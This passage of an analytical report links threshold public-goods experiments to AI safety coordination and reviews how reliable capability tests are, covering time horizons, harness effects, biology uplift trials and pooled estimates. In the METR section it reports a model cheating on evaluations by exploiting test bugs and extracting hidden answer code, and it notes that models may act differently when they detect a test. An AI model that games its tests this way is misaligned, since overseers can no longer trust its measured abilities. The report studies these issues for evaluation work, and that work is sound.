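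The 2026 experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations. When the range moved to 135 to 165, groups needed to pay 165 tokens to be completely safe, and none of the 25 groups did. Their median of 140 was close to the model's prediction of 143 for self-interested players and somewhat below the midpoint of 150. When the range was 145 to 155, the median of 148 was closer to the midpoint of 150 than to the predicted 153. In both conditions, the new proposals and pledges were typically below 150, so most groups weren't trying to reach the safe end of the range.

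A range of estimates for dangerous AI capability could produce the same behaviour. Suppose evaluators report that danger begins somewhere between two levels of capability, and developers agree to stop at the midpoint. If every level in the range is equally likely to be the threshold, they have agreed to a 50 per cent chance of crossing it. Publishing a single best estimate without its range would make that mistake easier. The safe choice is to stop at the lower end of the range, which corresponds to the upper end of the range of contributions in the games.

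### What "within 10 per cent" means

Hurlstone and colleagues describe their narrow warning as reducing uncertainty to within 10 per cent of the threshold value, and they also describe Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 145 to 155 chips as 10 per cent uncertainty. The two ranges aren't equally precise. Each is a tenth as wide as the widest range in its own experiment, but that widest range was 100 to 200 in the chip game and $0 to $240 in the 2025 game.

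The ranges can be compared by expressing half the width of each as a percentage of its midpoint. For $108 to $132, this is $12 out of $120, or 10 per cent. For 145 to 155 chips, it is 5 out of 150, or 3.3 per cent.

| Experiment | Possible thresholds | Label in the 2025 paper | On one scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 145–155 | 10% | ±3.3% | 75% average chance of avoiding the loss |
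| | 140–160 | 20% | ±6.7% | no chance |
| | 135–165 | 30% | ±10% | no chance |
| | 100–200 | 100% | ±33% | almost no chance |
| 2025 warnings | 108–132 | 10% | ±10% | 61% average chance |
| | 84–156 | 30% | ±30% | 38% average chance |
| | 0–240 (no warning) | none | ±100% | 42% average chance |
| 2026 warnings | 145–155 | none | ±3.3% | 36% of groups reached the middle |
| | 135–165 | none | ±10% | 28% reached the middle |
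| 2026, no warning | 50–150 | none | ±50% | 80% reached the middle |
| | 100–200 | none | ±33% | 28% reached the middle |

On this scale, the "10 per cent" warning that raised contributions in 2025 was exactly as imprecise as the "30 per cent" range at which all of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that uncertainty may have to fall to between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold value before people act together, but those two percentages are measured differently. They do note elsewhere that their narrow range was wider than Barrett and Dannenberg's, and offer this as one reason it helped less.

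Converting the figures doesn't produce a universal cut-off either. Ranges of ±10 per cent coincided with complete failure in the chip game and fairly good results in the 2025 game. Players in the chip game paid once, knowing only what others had promised, while players in the 2025 game could see each other's payments over ten rounds. The games also differed in their costs and losses, which determine how much a player gains by paying less. The 2026 results also show that a group facing a low threshold with ±50 per cent uncertainty can do better than one facing a high threshold with ±3.3 per cent.

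An AI evaluator therefore can't take 10 per cent as a target for precision. The percentage would also mean little, because it depends on where a scale starts. Ten per cent of the way up a scale of biology test scores is not the same amount of danger as 10 per cent of the way up a scale of computing power. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that somewhat better information may change nothing, as happened in 2025, when the wide warning removed 70 per cent of the uncertainty.

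### Pledges made after the warning

In the 2025 paper, proposals, pledges and payments differed more when the threshold was more uncertain. Groups with a known threshold or a narrow warning paid about what they had pledged. Groups with a wide warning or none pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. The paper averages the pledges made before rounds 1 and 6, so it doesn't show whether the later pledges were more reliable.

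In the 2026 study, Hurlstone and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how much each factor predicts when the others stay the same. Across all 150 groups, the first proposals and pledges did not usefully predict a group's total contribution, but the second ones did. When a group's average proposal before round 6 was 10 tokens higher, its total contribution was about 3 tokens higher. A pledge total that was 10 tokens higher went with a contribution about 2 tokens higher.

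For the warned groups, this is partly because players made their first pledges before the expected threshold changed. A player who pledged 20 tokens when the expected threshold was 100 had not said what they would do if it rose to 150. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend that countries submit new climate commitments whenever a precise warning arrives. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers, whose existing commitments may rest on older, more reassuring test results.

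The second pledges also had an unfair advantage, because players made them halfway through the game and the total that Hurlstone and colleagues tried to predict included the first five rounds. Somebody who had already paid 16 tokens could hardly pledge a total below 16, so the pledge partly recorded past payments. A fairer test would measure how well second pledges predict payments in rounds 6 to 10 alone. In one case, after the most precise warning, second pledges had no detectable relationship with total payments, probably because nearly all groups pledged and paid similar amounts.

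### Private and common signals

Every player who received a warning in these experiments knew that it was true and that the rest of the group had seen it too. AI developers who test their own models in private would not be certain of either. The closest experiment on whether sharing itself matters is in *Crossing the Point of No Return*, a 2011 working paper by Fischbacher, Güth and Levati in a University of Konstanz series.

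The experiment took place in Jena with 384 students in groups of four. Each player had 10 points to keep or contribute, and every contributed point gave each member of the group 0.4 points. Before choosing, each player saw a signal, a whole number from 3 to 8. The threshold was the sum of the four players' signals. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, all its members lost either 9 or 50 per cent of their earnings, depending on the condition.

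With common signals, all four players saw the same number, so anyone who saw a 5 knew that the threshold was 20. With private signals, the computer drew a separate number for each player. Someone who saw a 5 then knew only that the threshold was between 14 and 29.

The signal also served as a fair share, because the group would reach the threshold exactly if all players contributed the number they saw. If all four see a 5 and contribute 5 points, each earns 13 points. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute 5, the group misses the threshold, and that player loses part of the 16 points they would otherwise have earned. A 50 per cent loss leaves them with 8 points and a 9 per cent loss with about 14.6, so they gain from cheating only under the smaller loss.

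Groups with common signals reached the threshold significantly more often than groups with private ones. In theory, private signals should work as well, because when the loss is 50 per cent, a player who expects the others to follow their signals does best to follow their own, even without knowing what the others saw. With common signals, half of the choices were plans never to give less than the signal, compared with a third when signals were private. Plans to match the signal exactly made up 20 per cent of choices with common signals and 7 per cent with private ones.

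People with private signals tended to contribute amounts closer to the middle than their signals were. In the first period, those who saw a 3 gave about 4.4 points on average, and those who saw an 8 gave about 6.2. Fischbacher and colleagues had predicted this because they expected players to care about fairness. Someone with an 8 can guess that the others probably have lower numbers, and may resent contributing more than them. Someone with a 3 may feel obliged to give extra. These adjustments don't reliably cancel out. A group with two 3s and two 8s needs 22 points, but at those averages it would collect only about 21.

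Fischbacher and colleagues compare the common signal to a report from an international expert committee that all countries accept, and the private signals to each country's own view. AI developers with unpublished test results resemble the second case. A developer whose results look alarming may suspect that its rivals have seen milder ones and will give up less, so it may do less than its own evidence calls for.

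The comparison doesn't isolate sharing, because players with private signals were also less certain of the threshold. Either difference could explain why they did worse. Separating the two would require a third condition in which players receive different signals and then show them to each other. This would also be closer to pooled AI evaluations, where each developer contributes its own results. All players would then know the threshold, but those with an 8 would also know for certain that the rule required more of them than of the others, and they might refuse to follow it.

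Common signals made no difference to success when the loss was only 9 per cent. Players in both conditions contributed less and less over ten periods. In a final game for ten times as much money, almost no group would have reached the threshold, whether or not its members knew exactly where it was. Developers who expect to lose little from an AI accident will have no more reason to hold back than these players did, even if they all read the same evaluation.

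## Why players delay, and when delay becomes irreversible

In the 2026 experiment, the groups that received a warning had five rounds left to respond, and most fell short of the new midpoint. The warning came late, but groups can also run out of time when they know the target and deadline from the start.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the ten-round game that Dannenberg and colleagues and Hurlstone and colleagues later adapted. Six students started with €40 each and could each pay up to €4 a round towards a threshold of €120, the same amounts as in the later game with a known threshold. They saw each other's payments but could not exchange pledges. A group that fell short had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, so its average loss was the same as the certain 90 per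 cent loss in the later versions.

Half of the groups that faced this risk reached €120, and the others narrowly missed it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) points out that a near miss is the worst way to fail. Suppose five players pay €20 each and the sixth pays €18. The group has €118, and each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of keeping €20, worth €2 on average. If nobody had paid, each player would have had the same chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average.

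Players also tended to pay late, contributing significantly more in the second half of the game. But self-interest can't explain everything the students did. In groups that faced only a 10 per cent risk, a player who kept everything would lose €4 on average, far less than the €20 needed from each player. These groups still paid considerable sums, perhaps because the rules made regular payments seem proper.

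### Three reasons to wait

A player may wait in the hope that the others will pay enough without them, or for fear that the group will fail anyway and the money will be wasted. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) mentions both motives as possible explanations for the late payments in the 2008 game. The motives can't be distinguished from the payments alone, because both lead people to give little at first. They would lead to different behavior if the other players had already paid most of what the group needed. A fearful player would be reassured and could then pay, while someone hoping for a free ride would have even more reason to hold out.

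The remaining motive doesn't depend on the other players. Someone may delay because they expect protection to become cheaper, or expect to learn how much of it they need. For example, an AI developer might postpone a safeguard because research could make it cheaper next year, or because better tests could show that its models don't need it.

In *When delaying action becomes attractive*, Liang (2026) plans to test the effect of falling costs. Each group of four will need to buy 40 tokens within ten rounds, and each player can buy up to two tokens a round. If a group fails, each player has a 70 per cent chance of losing what remains of their £10. In one condition, a token always costs £0.50. In the other, the price starts at £0.85 and drops by £0.05 a round to £0.40.

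The cheapest way to reach the target costs £20 in both conditions, but it is risky when prices fall, because everyone has to buy nothing for five rounds and then two tokens in every remaining round. If one player skips a single purchase, the group can't reach 40. It would be safer for the group to buy four tokens in every round, but that would cost £25, or £1.25 more per player.

Liang registered the trial in July 2026 without results, and it is due to run until June 2027. It will compare success rates and the share of tokens that groups buy in the second half. With 60 groups in each condition, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in success rates of about 22 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

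The two warning experiments can't show whether people wait for better information, because the players didn't know any was coming. AI developers expect new test results, which gives them a reason to wait that the players didn't have.

### How extra rounds help and also cause delay

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that two parties who don't trust each other can divide a large payment into small ones, so that each risks only a little at a time to find out whether the other will keep paying. Hilbe and colleagues built a model to test whether extra rounds help in this way. They simulated populations in which more profitable strategies spread from one generation to the next, so the model doesn't assume that anyone reasons perfectly.

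Their simplest case has two players. Suppose each has $20, and together they must pay $20 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing everything they have left. If there is only one round, each can pay $10 and keep $10. But if only one pays, that player's remaining $10 is worth $1 on average, and the other's $20 is worth $2. A player should therefore pay $10 only if the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine.

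With two rounds, each player can pay $0 or $10 in each round and can respond in the second to what the other did in the first. This allows eight strategies, of which four explain most of what happens:

| Strategy | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Early payer | Pays $10 | Pays nothing |
| Late payer | Pays nothing | Pays $10 whatever the other did |
| Conditional cooperator | Pays nothing | Pays $10 only if the other has paid |
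| Wait and see | Pays nothing | Pays $10 only if the other has not paid |

Two conditional cooperators fail because each waits for the other to contribute first. If an early contributor replaces one of them, the pair succeeds, because the first contribution prompts the second. Early contributors can therefore help a population escape a state in which nobody contributes.

But an early payer who meets a wait-and-see player fails, because that player sees the first $10 and keeps their own money. A late payer would have succeeded with the same partner. Once most of the population is willing to pay, paying late becomes safer than paying early. In the simulations, as the loss after a failure became almost certain, players came to pay twice as often in the second round as in the first.

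Hilbe and colleagues found the same two effects in larger groups. More rounds made groups more likely to reach the target, especially at intermediate risk. At low risk, players had no reason to contribute, while at high risk most populations learned to do so. Average earnings were lowest at intermediate risk, where players stood to lose a lot but often failed to cooperate. Large groups needed a higher risk than small ones before they would contribute, and some still failed to reach the target with twelve rounds, even when failure meant a nearly certain loss.

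Delay can also work as a commitment. In the 2008 game, a player who has paid nothing after five rounds can pay at most €20 in the remaining five, which is exactly a fair share. The others know that this player can't cover for them, so they have to pay their own shares or lose. Abou Chakra and Traulsen found that this strategy dominated their simulations when the risk was high. They also varied the maximum payment per round. When each player had to pay ten units in total, players paid in every round if the limit was one unit, but didn't start until round nine if it was five.

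Real people delayed less than these simulations predict. The students played only once, so they had no chance to learn that paying late is safer, and Hilbe and colleagues expect experienced players to delay more. The students may also have felt obliged to pay a fair amount each round, which the model leaves out. In the model, a late payment also does as much good as an early one. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen added interest to the common account, so that early payments grew, players paid mainly in the first half of the game.

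### An unknown deadline

All these players knew when the game would end. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) removed that certainty for some groups. They ran the experiment with university students in Brussels, using the 2008 rules and amounts but with points instead of euros and no mention of the climate.

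Twelve groups knew the game would last ten rounds. For fourteen others, the computer rolled a die after round 8 and after every later round, and the game had a one in three chance of ending each time. For the other fifteen groups, the rolls began after round 6 and the chance was one in five. The players knew these rules and that the game would last ten rounds on average.

That average is a poor guide to when a group should finish paying. A few very long games raise it, so most games end sooner. The game has a 56 per cent chance of ending before round 10 when the rolls begin after round 8, and a 59 per cent chance when they begin after round 6. A group that pays 12 points a round, as if it were sure to have ten rounds, will therefore usually run out of time.

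Players with an uncertain deadline did pay earlier, and the more uncertain it was, the more they paid in the first five rounds. This was true both of groups that reached the target and of groups that missed it. But paying earlier didn't make them more successful. Eight of the twelve groups with a known deadline reached the target. Groups with the less uncertain deadline did about as well, and those with the more uncertain one did worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players held back from paying even more at the start because they couldn't be sure others would follow. The lower success rate may also be due to chance, since the paper found no significant change in success with uncertainty.

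Uncertainty also made contributions less equal, with fewer players contributing exactly their fair share of 20 points. In successful groups with an uncertain deadline, players tended to contribute more after a round in which the others had contributed more. With a known deadline, there was no such reliable connection, and most players contributed their fair share regardless of what the others did.

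AI developers also face an uncertain deadline, because nobody knows when someone will build a dangerous system. The experiment suggests that this uncertainty could encourage them to act early. But the players knew the odds that the game would end and exactly how much they had to pay. Developers know neither, and uncertainty about the threshold can make them do less.

### When the late rush never comes

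The results from the Brussels groups with a known deadline cast doubt on whether players generally delay. These groups paid about 12 points a round on average, almost exactly the pace they needed. Payments dipped slightly after round 5 and recovered only in round 10. Few individuals were that steady (only 11 of the 72 players paid exactly 2 points in every round), but the groups didn't leave most of their payments until the end.

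The 2025 warning experiment is a clearer exception. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240 and no warning came, payments fell over the ten rounds (p = 0.004), and they fell faster in the second half. When the threshold was known to be $120, Hurlstone and colleagues found no significant change from round to round (p = 0.545), so there was no late rush in that case either.

The value of a last-minute payment helps explain why. Suppose the group has $118 in the final round, a player has $22 left, and nobody else will pay more.

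| | Threshold known to be $120 | Threshold anywhere from $0 to $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Player pays $2 | Keeps $20 | Keeps $11.00 on average |
| Player pays nothing | Keeps $2.20 | Keeps about $11.94 on average |

When the threshold is known, the payment saves the group and leaves the player $17.80 better off, so players who have put off paying have a strong reason to catch up. When the threshold is uncertain, the payment raises the group's chance of avoiding the loss by less than one percentage point and leaves the player worse off, so they have no selfish reason to catch up.

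Falling behind may also discourage people who would otherwise pay. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better overall when they could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. Cooperative players who could do this were more willing to keep investing when their group had fallen behind, but free riders did not respond to it.

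If AI developers resemble the 2025 players, a rival that promises to act later may never do so. A rush of safety work is more likely when everyone can see how much work remains and what the deadline is.

### The latest starting date

A group that wants to catch up can do so only if enough rounds remain. In the 2026 game, five players could each contribute at most 4 tokens a round, so the group could add at most 20 a round and 100 in the last five rounds. A group that needed 150 tokens therefore had to have at least 50 before the last five rounds.

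The general condition for being able to reach the threshold is:

C + N × m × (T − t) ≥ Q

Here C is what the group has paid after t rounds, N is the number of players, m is the most each can pay per round, T is the total number of rounds, and Q is the threshold. Once the left side is smaller than Q, the group can't reach the threshold even if every player pays the maximum in every remaining round.

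For a group that has paid nothing, dividing Q by N × m gives the number of rounds it needs. For 150 tokens this is 150/20 = 7.5, so it needs eight rounds and must start by round 3. The same calculation gives the latest possible start in the other games:

| Game | Amount needed | Most the group can pay per round | Rounds needed | First round after which the game can end | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
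| Milinski and colleagues | €120 | €24 | 5 | 10 | Round 6 |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, less uncertain deadline | 120 points | 24 points | 5 | 8 | Round 4 |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, more uncertain deadline | 120 points | 24 points | 5 | 6 | Round 2 |
| Liang | 40 tokens | 8 tokens | 5 | 10 | Round 6 |
| 2026 warning experiment, middle of the original range | 100 tokens | 20 tokens | 5 | 10 | Round 6 |
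| 2026 warning experiment, top of the 145–155 range | 155 tokens | 20 tokens | 8 | 10 | Round 3 |
| 2026 warning experiment, top of the 135–165 range | 165 tokens | 20 tokens | 9 | 10 | Round 2 |

The warnings in 2026 came before round 6, which would have been far too late for groups that had paid nothing. The actual groups had paid about 60 tokens by then, about what Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts for a cooperative group facing the original range. From there, a group could reach at most 160. If the warning put the threshold between 135 and 165, the group could no longer guarantee safety, and its best possible chance of reaching the threshold was about 83 per cent. If the warning put it between 145 and 155, the group could still guarantee safety, but only if its members made the maximum payment on at least 23 of their 25 remaining turns.

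When the threshold is uncertain, the harm from delay therefore builds gradually. Each round in which this group contributes nothing lowers the highest total it can reach by 20 tokens. Its best possible chance of avoiding the loss starts to fall once that total drops below the top of the threshold range, and reaches zero once it drops below the bottom.

The latest possible start is also unsafe, because it works only if everyone contributes the maximum from then on. The median totals in the warned groups were 140 and 148 tokens. If a typical group had 60 halfway through, it contributed roughly 80 to 88 afterwards, or 16 to 18 a round. At 16 a round, a group needs ten rounds to collect 150 tokens, so it has to start immediately. To find a safe starting date, a group should use the highest threshold it considers possible, the earliest date on which time could run out, and the pace it can realistically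 keep up.

Waiting for information isn't always a mistake. A group that expects a precise warning at half-time could contribute 50 tokens in the first half, instead of the 75 needed for an even pace towards 150. It could then stop if the warning put the threshold at 50, or still reach 150 if everyone contributed the maximum in the second half. An intermediate target could keep the group from falling below that 50-token minimum. But 50 tokens would not be enough if the threshold turned out to be 165, which was outside the original range, so a group has to allow for its first estimate being too optimistic.

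The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, with lead time in place of the rounds needed. Suppose a company needs twelve months to protect its model weights from theft, and in eighteen months at the earliest it could have a model dangerous enough to need that protection. It can wait six months for better tests. If it waits longer, it may have to delay the model or keep it without adequate protection, even if the tests then show exactly where the danger begins.

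## What capability tests measure, and how much pooling them helps

A company that waits six months for better tests will probably learn more about its model than about where danger begins. In the threshold games, the players knew how much was in the pot and were unsure only of how much they needed. An AI developer is unsure both how capable its model is and how much capability is dangerous.

Suppose capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A model scores 60 on a test, give or take 10 points, and experts think danger begins somewhere between 50 and 90. The model could then be anywhere from 20 points past the threshold to 40 points short of it. If a perfect test showed that the model was at exactly 60, it could still be anywhere from 10 points past to 30 points short. Removing all uncertainty about the model's capability would therefore narrow the range of possible distances from the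 threshold by only a third, from 60 points to 40.

### One model, several scores

Even the first unknown is hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, published three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50 per cent. According to the news site Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

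The estimates differ because the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
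| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Copying the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task, so the first rule may underestimate the model and the third may overestimate it. The second left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The choice of rule changes the estimate at least 24-fold, while the confidence interval under the usual rule covers only an eightfold range. Anyone who received only the usual estimate and its interval would have missed most of the uncertainty.

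METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities suggested it was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also believes prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore set the same tasks, apply the same scoring rule and still get different results.

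Test software can matter as much as scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the test's creator, ARC Prize, reports two scores for OpenAI's next flagship model on the same games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference was in the software connecting the model to the games, often called a harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

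| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard column shows why elicitation matters. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A tester who stopped at low effort would have reported 17.5 per cent, less than a third of the same model's score at maximum effort. The test in the Provider Adapter column has become too easy. All six scores are within about three points of each other, so they hardly show whether extra reasoning helps, and they leave almost no room for a better model to score higher.

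The difference between the two harnesses also made AI progress look faster than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that preserving reasoning and condensing histories made a large difference to Sol's score as well. A rival that saw only the headline scores would have overestimated how far OpenAI had advanced in a few months.

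Both Astra scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but anyone testing for them would also have to choose between these kinds of harness. They usually need something closer to the second measurement, since someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the software that makes it work best.

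Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good or bad result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### From a score to real harm

Judging danger from a test score requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they would need and which steps AI could make easier. One common threat model involves a novice who wants to make a virus.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, while the latest AI models scored 55 to 61 per cent. When models did worse than experts, companies could use such scores to help rule out danger. METR (2026) argued in a February post that this no longer works, because models now beat experts on most biology tests. A high score doesn't show that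 a model is dangerous either.

Researchers can study the next link in the chain by measuring uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that "uplift" usually refers to how access to AI changes what people can do. The paper avoids the term because it implies an improvement, which trials don't always find.

On computer-based tasks, the improvement can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some novices could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and others had only the internet. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice,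 so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

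*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 forecasters predicted the results before they came out. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Hong and colleagues when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
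| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, it would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting such an increase.

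Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also combined all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

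The result also depends on how well people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Many novices in the AI group failed the DNA task because they used the wrong materials, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which draws on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had instead taken the result to mean that novices lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot could provide. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. This raises the success rate for the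 hands-on part from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to as much as 41 per cent (12 of 29), though the 29 may also have been more skilled than the rest.

Rodriguez and colleagues blame the failure partly on bad advice from the models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so part of what held novices back in 2025 may be gone. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence anyway, because the simplest ways to misuse biology take only basic skills. A randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the best way to find out whether novices now do better, but nobody appears to have published one.

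A larger trial from July 2026 tested planning instead of laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased AI model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 per cent of the rating scale, and appeared both when people started from scratch and when they revised an existing plan.

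Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level about equally often for chemical plans (69 per cent) and radiological ones (68 per cent). The quality of the model's answers was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped people. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which developed the model, and they report that it no longer exceeded their limits after the company added safeguards. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are only expert predictions of what would have worked.

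Testers can sometimes make a test more realistic by having the model attempt the whole harmful task in a safe setting. This is easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can attack a copy of a company's network without hurting anyone. The copy may still be easier to break into than the original, for instance if nobody is watching for intruders.

The choice of threat model limits all of this evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial that finds no danger from novices therefore doesn't rule out danger from people with more training. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

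### From uplift to a threshold

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not show how much uplift is too much. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

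When the forecasters then imagined that a new trial had found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success thus roughly doubled the expected risk, presumably because an attacker would face many other obstacles. In these forecasts the risk rises gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes unacceptable, so developers who write danger levels into their policies have to decide for themselves where to set them.

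After seeing the real results and each other's forecasts, the forecasters agreed more closely about the risk. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This is some evidence that sharing test results can narrow disagreement about danger. But the forecasters saw both at the same time, so some may have just moved towards the group. That could still make cooperation easier, but it wouldn't make the estimates more accurate.

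### How much averaging helps

If one test is unreliable, several developers could pool and average their results. This helps less if their tests go wrong in the same way.

Suppose that n tests measure the same quantity, each with a typical error of σ (its standard deviation). The correlation between any two tests' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of a single test, which is the square of its typical error, is σ². To find the variance of the average:

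1. Add the variances of the n tests, which gives nσ².
2. Add what each pair of tests has in common. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each contributes ρσ².
3. Divide by n², because averaging divides the total error by n.

The result simplifies to:

Variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of tests grows, because errors peculiar to one test tend to cancel out. The first term does not depend on n at all, so no amount of averaging removes the errors that the tests share. If a single test has a typical error of 30 per cent, the average has these errors:

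| Number of tests | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 19% | 24% | 28% |
| 9 | 10% | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| 100 | 3% | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| No limit | 0% | 13% | 21% | 27% |

Pooling nine independent tests reduces the error from 30 per cent to 10. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling nine reduces it only to 22 per cent, and no number of tests reduces it below 21. Two independent tests would do as well as an unlimited number of tests with that correlation. The correlations in the table are only examples, but tests that use the same questions or software probably share much of their error.

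The 2025 warnings reliably raised payments when they put the threshold within 10 per cent either side of the midpoint, but not when the range was 30 per cent either side. This does not show that nine independent tests could make the same difference for AI, because the warnings were about the threshold, while most capability tests are about the model. The warnings also gave firm limits, whereas an estimate with a typical error of 10 per cent is off by more than 10 per cent about one time in three.

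Averaging can make an estimate worse. The average of Astra's two scores is 81.3 per cent, which it didn't score with either harness. If nine testers fail to get a dangerous result and a tenth legitimately gets one, the tenth has shown that the model can do it, and the other nine may have used worse tools or prompts. For dangerous abilities, developers should therefore give the most weight to the highest score that others can reproduce. They should require reproduction because the highest of many scores may be partly due to luck.

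### Sharing that reduces shared error

Developers who share only their final scores can cancel out some of their separate errors if they tested the same thing. Nine companies that each test their own model don't produce nine measurements of the same model. They also can't tell from the scores alone whether a difference comes from the models or the tests, as the earlier comparison of 99.9 and 7.8 per cent showed.

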